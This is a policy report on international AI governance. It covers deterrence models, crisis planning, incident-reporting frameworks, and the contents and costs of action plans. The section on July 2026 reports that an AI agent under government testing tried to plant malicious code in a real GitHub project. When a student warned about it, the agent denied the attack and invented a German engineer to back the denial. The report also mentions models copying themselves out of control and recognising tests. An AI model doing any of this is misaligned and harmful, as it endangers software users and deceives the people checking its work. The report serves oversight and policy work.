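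Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments are becoming more afraid of AI. Most of their evidence from governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order and the first safety institutes. Since then the United States has repealed the order and rejected global governance of AI. The US–China incident channel is a more recent sign of shared concern, but it requires very little of either country.

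Fear of catastrophe also makes cheating harder to deter, because the governments with the best reason to sign an agreement may be the least willing to enforce it by racing. In Gan's example, the other country responds to cheating by resuming development, and this threat is credible because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the underlying scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause has a 2.3% chance. At those risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation ends at month 10.4.

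States would need penalties that don't add to the danger, such as cutting off trade, chips or access to AI services. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Benefits that arrive every few months would give China more reason to comply than a single large concession at signing, because cheating would put later benefits at risk. Chips would be a risky reward, because in Gan's model extra computing power helps a cheat catch up sooner. Medicines or supervised access to computing power would be safer.

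Even well-designed rewards may stop working as the technology advances. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, each with some chance that one country achieves a decisive breakthrough. If rushing is still worth the risk to a country when the breakthrough comes, the benefits of caution in each round have to outweigh that temptation. Those benefits must be nine times as large when the chance of a breakthrough is 50% as when it is 10%. Rewards that keep a country in an agreement early on could therefore be far too small near the end, when cheating would do the most harm.

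## Incident reporting and emergency response across borders

Governments that don't trust one another enough to limit AI development can still prepare for an AI emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that rapid progress on binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis, and that states should prepare for one now.

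### How a crisis could lead to rules

Wilkinson and colleagues see four obstacles to binding rules today: the rivalry between the United States and China, weak international bodies, companies with far more money and expertise than their regulators, and growing disagreement about basic facts, including how large the risks are.

A crisis can weaken these obstacles for a short time, because doing nothing becomes politically expensive. Three earlier crises turned out very differently:

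- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Stricter international rules for banks followed, though poorer countries had little say in them.
- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks after hospitals lost access to patient data. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan.
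- COVID-19 did far more damage but produced little lasting international machinery. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if it harms all the major powers, has a clear cause and falls within the remit of institutions that already work. They therefore want governments to draft treaty text in advance, in modules that negotiators can combine to suit the emergency. The ozone treaty is a precedent, since a draft amendment on refrigerant gases existed for years before states adopted it in 2016.

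They also recommend giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and forming joint rapid-response teams among allies. Emergency powers would take effect under conditions defined beforehand and stay subject to the courts. Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and officials would rehearse emergency responses and set up back-channels to their foreign counterparts.

Three cases chosen for their variety can illustrate this argument but not prove it. Events since March 2026 give it some support. The summer's AI break-ins came shortly before the White House Accord, the US–China incident channel and the Paris Call, so even near misses may prompt some government action.

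The harder problem is that an AI crisis may not meet the paper's conditions. An AI agent is more likely to harm one company or one small country than every major power at once, and investigators may need weeks to find the cause. The first serious loss of control could also leave nobody alive to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best". Its main attraction is that most of the preparations would be useful even if governments agreed on limits first.

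### Plans for when prevention fails

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar lack of preparation among the companies. It compares the safety policies of leading developers with practice in nuclear safety, public health and critical infrastructure. The paper argues from existing research and is not a systematic survey.

The policies largely assume that a company's precautions will work. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself, there is no agreement on how serious that would be or who should act first. Mengesha finds no shared vocabulary for failures that cross between fields, no agreed procedure for escalating them, and no common knowledge of what other organisations would do.

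Preparation is a public good, since the organisation that prepares pays the cost while everyone benefits. This weakens the incentive to prepare, and uncertainty weakens it further. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to avoid crossing it, although they all preferred to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

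1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file a plan for each. The plan covers what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios and plans.

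The comparison might show, for example, that a developer expects its cloud provider to cut off a model within an hour, while the provider intends to wait for a court order. Organisations with good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The registry could start in one country or between two allies.

Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out. This worry is serious because companies have often quietly weakened their safety frameworks. Drills would expose some of these plans, but nobody has tried the registry yet.

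### What a reporting system needs

These plans help only if the right people hear about an incident. A reporting system therefore needs a common definition of an incident, or countries will count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, which matters because countries can learn from near misses without anyone having been harmed.

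Severity levels help the recipient of a report judge how urgently to respond. The nuclear industry has an international scale of seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Deadlines stop a company or government from delaying a report until it has an explanation it is comfortable with. For example, states must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

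The body that receives incident reports needs staff who can act on them at any hour. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and withholds details that would help attackers. People who report incidents need protection from dismissal or prosecution. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each group sees different problems.

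The OECD and the EU have each built part of such a system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard form. The table compares that form with the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice.

| | OECD framework | EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A voluntary data format | Binding on developers, with fines |
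| What counts | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment; a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Severity | Five levels, from hazard to disaster | Serious incidents only |
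| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Whichever body a country chooses | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Left to national law | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Protection for people who report | Left to national law | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

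The OECD form has 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the reporter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional. A report without those details may be acceptable for statistics, but a foreign government could do little with it as a warning. The EU's rules are much closer to a warning system, though they leave out most near misses and serve only the EU.

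### Who learned what in July 2026

One incident that summer shows how information travels without a common system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

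In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2026) describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent denied it, then invented a German engineer to support its denial. Demir began to doubt himself, but he checked the code with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and stood by his warning.

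| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July | The agents act unnoticed by AISI. Around this time, Demir finds the malicious code and takes its author for a human hacker. |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers, discovers the attack and stops all the tests within about an hour. |
| By 4 August | GitHub and the users whom the agent had contacted learn that it was an AI. |
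| 4 August | The public gets a redacted account. |
| 20 August | Reuters names the program and Demir. |

On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's own analysis was still under way on 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 23 October, twelve weeks after the test, AISI published its examination of why the model had attacked.

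AISI handled the aftermath well once it learned of the attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that other organisations may have no comparable way to alert third parties. But the first person to spot the attack had no way of knowing that he should report an AI incident. AISI's public summary does not mention warning another government, although the developer, the platform and the student were all in the United States.

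The case does not fit the official categories either. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which suggests a hazard in the OECD's terms, but the OECD's automated monitor, which compiles entries from news reports, classified it as an incident. The EU's duty would probably not have applied, because the attack failed. The monitor's entry, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (OECD, 2026), also wrongly names a British government lab as the AI's developer, so a foreign official relying on it would have asked the wrong organisation for help.

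### A warning that has to cross three countries

In a hypothetical case, a company in California develops a model, and a customer runs agents on a copy hosted in Ireland. One of the agents breaks into a payment system that Kenyan banks share. Payments stop for two days, but nobody is hurt.

1. The banks alert Kenya's central bank and its national cyber response team. They can see an attack from an Irish address but not that an AI agent is behind it.
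2. The Kenyan team contacts its Irish counterpart. This channel works today, because such teams routinely exchange warnings. The data centre can then cut off the customer.
3. The customer or the data centre may tell the developer, if either realises that the model was responsible. Only the developer can check whether agents elsewhere are doing the same thing.
4. The developer decides whether it has to tell a government. California's law mainly covers incidents that involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so this one probably would not count. Under the EU's rules the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible and happened outside the EU.
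5. If the developer does report to the EU's AI Office, the office may share confidential details only with foreign authorities that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. It has no duty to warn Kenya or other countries where the model is running.

Ireland would therefore hear of the attack quickly, but information about the model would probably go no further than the developer or Brussels. The US–China incident channel serves only those two governments, and the Paris Call's signatories have promised early warning without saying how it would work. A Kenyan official might know whom to call, because Kenya, the EU and the United States all belong to the network of AI safety institutes, but the network has no emergency role.

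Under aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based. Each can send a representative to the investigation. A similar rule for AI would require Kenya to alert the United States and Ireland. It would also need to require the developer's country to warn everyone else who uses the model.

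### Would anyone report, and would it be in time?

States may hide incidents because reporting them could reveal weaknesses to rivals. In 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, and only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Yet it signed the convention on early notification that September. The convention requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, but makes reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary. Even a secretive government can therefore accept a narrow reporting duty that protects military secrets.

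This precedent is weaker for AI, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation from a nuclear accident, while an AI incident may leave no trace that outsiders can recognise. Governments would therefore need reports from victims, platforms and whistleblowers as well as from each other. Even when outsiders detect an accident, the country where it happened may deny it. In 2017 European stations detected a radioactive cloud that scientists traced to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that there had been an accident.

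Companies have a different reason to stay silent, because a report can become evidence in court. Even a government tester faces this problem. After the July test, The Record asked Britain's Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes, and the office did not immediately answer (*Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*).

Aviation separates learning from blame. International rules make preventing future accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. AI companies could get similar protection for near misses. Extending it to serious harm would be a mistake, because victims would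 lose their claim to compensation and developers would have less reason to be careful.

The hardest objection to answer is that an international response would come too late. AISI needed only an hour to stop its agents, but they had been active for up to three days before anyone there noticed. In that time, a more capable system could copy itself widely, well before governments could agree on an alert.

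Governments can save time by deciding beforehand how they will respond to each warning, and by acting without waiting for the developer's country. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States, where Boeing designs its aircraft, followed two days later. A country could likewise suspend an AI model on its own territory at once. Suspension would work against a fault that recurs, as Boeing's did, but would do little against a system that had already escaped, so reporting is most useful while incidents are still small enough for someone to stop.

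## What an action plan would have to contain

Most AI safety texts that governments have signed are declarations. An action plan assigns each task, sets a deadline, provides funding, defines success, and sets a consequence for failure.

In the Paris Call, the signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models. An action plan might give the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes $3 million from the signatories and until 30 June 2027 to publish a shared test for dangerous hacking ability. The test would succeed if the three institutes, working separately, reached the same verdict on at least nine out of ten models. If they failed or missed the date, every signatory would use the British institute's own test until a better one was ready. Governments can accept a default like this more easily than a punishment, and it ensures that nobody gains by stalling.

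### Four plans written for governments

The most recent of the four is *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. It proposes that the UN's Global Dialogue produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a short framework text with six annexes. The annexes would cover tests for frontier models, the integrity of public information, access to AI infrastructure, governments' own use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and options for future institutions. Governments would spend six months setting priorities, a year discussing the substance with the UN's scientific panel, and six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly.

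This plan has actors and a calendar, but it measures progress by the documents produced. Funding would be voluntary, and the annexes would be "frameworks rather than binding obligations", so a state would lose nothing by ignoring them. Even this plan may be hard to negotiate. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence from the first Dialogue, and none mentions tests or thresholds for frontier models. One reason, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that the universal membership that makes the forum legitimate also makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept.

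The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body of national safety authorities, which would agree on model registration, incident reports and tripwires (warning signs that set off a response). Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance, which makes this the only one of the four plans with a specific penalty between states. The statement contains no dates or sums of money.

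The Future of Life Institute wrote its proposals for particular summits, so they are the most specific about who does what. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked governments to meet every six months and to have a blueprint for a global agency ready by the next summit, ideally in May 2024. Britain would act as temporary secretariat. The next summit took place that month, but it led to a network of testing institutes and no agency. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) set separate tasks for France, China, the United States, the EU's AI Office, the institutes and countries with little infrastructure. The institutes, for example, were to publish their findings every quarter.

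The fourth proposal, by twenty-five academics, is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. It is the clearest of the proposals about money and consequences. It calls for large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and for regulators to hold developers liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slowed. National governments would have to do almost all of this, and the paper leaves open how states would hold one another to it.

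| Component | Camelli and de Mooij | IDAIS | Future of Life Institute | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and thresholds | Shared risk categories, still to be written | Early-warning thresholds set below red lines | Red lines on self-copying or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception | Capability milestones |
| Common evaluation | Yes, in the first annex | Mutual recognition of national frameworks | Standards for institutes' audits | Rigorous assessment, but national |
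| Incident reporting | None | Yes, with contingency plans | Global database | Compulsory, to national regulators |
| Verification | None | Research funds first, checks between states later | Mapping and monitoring of large computing clusters | Monitoring of supercomputer use |
| Responsible body | Light secretariat, with options for more | Body of national safety authorities | Global agency | Well-funded national institutions |
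| Duties on developers | Only for information platforms and government contractors | Safety cases and audits | Audits, licences and liability | Safety cases, audits, licences and liability |
| Inducements and penalties | Access to infrastructure; no penalty | Market access | No release after a failed audit | Liability; power to halt development |
| Help for states with little capacity | Shared computing power, data and a trust fund | None | Advice on local research and cyber defence | None |
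| Revision | A successor process, undefined | Regular updates of good practice | Frequent summits; updated standards | Automatic, at each milestone |

None of the four meets all five conditions. Governments could take the calendar from the first or third, the market penalty from IDAIS, and the funding and domestic enforcement from the academics.

### The nine components

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. A working plan also needs domestic law, funding, reasons for countries to join, and a way to amend it. For each component, the table gives a version small enough to adopt now and a stronger one.

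| Component | Minimum useful version | Stronger version | Who could adopt the minimum now | What blocks the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and thresholds | A compute threshold for reporting, and two or three dangerous capabilities described in words | Capability limits that nobody may pass without approval | Governments that signed the Paris Call | No agreed measure of danger; US–China rivalry |
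| Common evaluation | Several institutes run one test on the same models and publish whether they agree | Countries accept each other's verdicts; testers get access during training | The network of institutes | Developers control access; models can recognise tests |
| Incident reporting | An officer on duty at all hours in each country, and a short common form | Compulsory reports within 24 hours, including near misses | The network's members; the US and China in their own channel | Fear of lawsuits and of exposing weaknesses |
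| Verification | Declarations of large data centres, and a joint research fund | Inspections, and checks in or around chips | Allies, at one another's sites | Unready technology; secrecy |
| Responsible body | About 20 staff inside an existing network | An agency with inspectors and its own budget | Britain, as the network's coordinator | American opposition to new institutions |
| Duties on developers | A published safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | A safety case that a regulator approves before training or release | The EU and California have much of this; other legislatures could copy it | Slow legislatures; no proven way to show that an advanced model is safe |
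| Inducements and penalties | Shared test results and computing power for states that report | Market access that depends on compliance | Any group that shares such resources | Proof of a breach; fear of retaliation |
| Help for states with little capacity | A travel fund, and second opinions from foreign institutes | Regional computing and testing centres | Donor governments and the UN | Reliance on voluntary money |
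| Revision | A review on a fixed date every year | Rules that tighten automatically | Any group of states | Reluctance to accept changes in advance |

*How to Catch a GPU* explains that a compute threshold can apply to either the total operations in a training run or the speed of a computing cluster. The agreement must also list which chips count. Officials can estimate a cluster's top speed by counting its chips, but to verify total operations they have to learn what the chips did. A plan without advanced verification should therefore begin with a threshold on speed.

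Capability thresholds need a margin for error, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. If a model becomes dangerous when it can finish all ten steps of a simulated attack, a plan might set the threshold at six. IDAIS's proposed early-warning thresholds serve this purpose.

The safety case is the most demanding duty on developers. Regulators now mostly have to find a fault before they can act, whereas under a safety-case rule the developer would first have to convince them that its system is safe. Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about how capable AI will become could still support such a rule, because developers of limited systems could easily comply. Developers of the most advanced models may be unable to, since the leaders of Britain's institute know of no method that makes a model always behave as intended. The rule would then effectively ban those models, and legislators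 should decide beforehand whether they want that.

Inducements matter because governments disagree about the danger. Ho and colleagues expected that, without a consensus on risk, an international body would struggle to get its standards adopted. A government that doubts the risk may still want free test results or computing power. Penalties are harder to enforce, even with good inspectors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies provide indispensable checks, but that enforcement remains difficult when relations between states are tense.

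Camelli and de Mooij cite a finding that more than 150 countries have none of the large data centres used for AI work. States with little capacity need someone who can receive a warning and cut off a system, but they don't need to test frontier models from scratch. The Future of Life Institute suggests that every partnership between a country and a foreign AI company have a contingency plan and a named contact on each side, and this would cost almost nothing.

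Governments have to revise a compute threshold often, because more efficient training soon makes any fixed threshold too high. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that Britain promote a limit that governments would revise as the technology advanced. A treaty could put the threshold in a technical annex that a large majority can amend, so that parliaments don't have to ratify every change.

### Costs and staff

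The international part of the minimum plan is cheap. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year, including overheads.

- **Emergency desk:** A week has 168 hours, and one person can cover about 33 after leave and training. Two officers on duty at all times therefore require ten employees, or $2 million a year.
- **Secretariat:** Twenty employees cost $4 million.
- **Travel fund:** Two officials from each of 100 poorer countries, attending two meetings a year at $5,000 a trip, cost $2 million.

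This comes to $8 million a year, not counting any testing or research. The chips for a single training run of 10^26 operations cost more than a hundred times as much.

National institutions need far more money. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compared the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the agency that regulates American food and medicines. An AI regulator oversees far fewer companies, so it wouldn't need 670 times as much, but $10 million is not much for examining several frontier developers. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a Senate committee's bill for 2027 would give $414.2 million to the bureau that enforces export controls on all sensitive goods, including chips. Judging by that budget, a serious verification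 system would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Keeping funding reliable may be harder than raising it. The General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions, which donors can stop. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, proposes a trust fund like the one that pays for participation in the UN's climate panel. Institutes also have to recruit testers from the same small group of experts as the companies, which can pay much more.

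### What can start now, and what has to wait

Governments could adopt the minimum versions of most components by June 2027, using existing institutions. They could name duty officers, agree on a form, choose a shared test, declare their largest data centres and second a few people to a secretariat. The second Global Dialogue, on 3–4 May in New York, falls within that period. Finlay wants the UN's scientific panel to have a formal way to contribute to the preparations, and calls this a "no regret" step. The Dialogue's new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks to agree "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That deadline could help, though governments could meet it with very general wording.

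A second group of measures needs new law or technology. Compulsory reports, safety cases and liability require legislation in most countries, and testing bodies need a legal basis to survive a change of government. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI, the American testing body, into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The stronger forms of verification need technology that is not yet good enough, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

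Limits on frontier training, inspections of American and Chinese data centres, and penalties against either country depend on agreement between those two governments. Other states can prepare for this stage of the plan but cannot complete it without them.

The components also depend on one another:

- A capability threshold needs an agreed measure, which in turn needs tests that give the same result in different laboratories.
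- A penalty against a state needs proof of a breach, so it depends on verification and on a body whose findings the parties accept.
- A ban on selling unsafe models is easier to defend under world trade rules if it rests on an international standard.
- Advanced verification needs about five years of serious research, by Harack and colleagues' estimate. Governments that want it in 2032 have to fund it in 2027, long before they use it.

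Incident reporting is the natural first step because it depends on almost nothing else in the plan. Governments can also fine companies before international verification is in place, since a national regulator can already demand documents from firms in its own market.

Someone who believes the danger is close could reasonably reject this order. Finke would not copy the slow start of the ozone convention, because AI advances much faster than ozone loss did. Acting early means relying on cruder checks, such as counting chips or switching them off, but this makes sense if waiting five years is more dangerous than missing some violations.

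### Where the different camps could agree

Incident reporting has the widest support. The United States wants warning of attacks on its companies, China's action plan calls for sharing information about threats, and small states want to know when to disconnect a system. Supporters of a binding limit can expect incident reports to strengthen their case. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists incident sharing among the main AI subjects at talks France hosted in 2026.

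Most camps could also support common tests, as long as each government decides what to do with the results. American officials would get regular information about Chinese models, and advocates of limits would get the measurements that limits require. The agreement would break down if it required governments to stop a developer whose model failed a test.

Chip tracking can serve two incompatible purposes. The US government wants to catch smugglers, while supporters of a halt want to verify that both the United States and China comply. A system that tracks only exported American chips might make China distrust a mutual system later, so officials who want to keep a mutual system possible should design the equipment for both countries to use.

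The camps cannot agree on who may order a developer to stop. Supporters of a halt want an international body to have that power, and the Trump administration rejects any such body. Governments could instead write the same capability milestones and responses into their own laws. Gradualists could support that, and so could Americans who want national control but accept regulation. Supporters of a halt would consider this arrangement fragile, because any of those governments could repeal its law, as the United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI.
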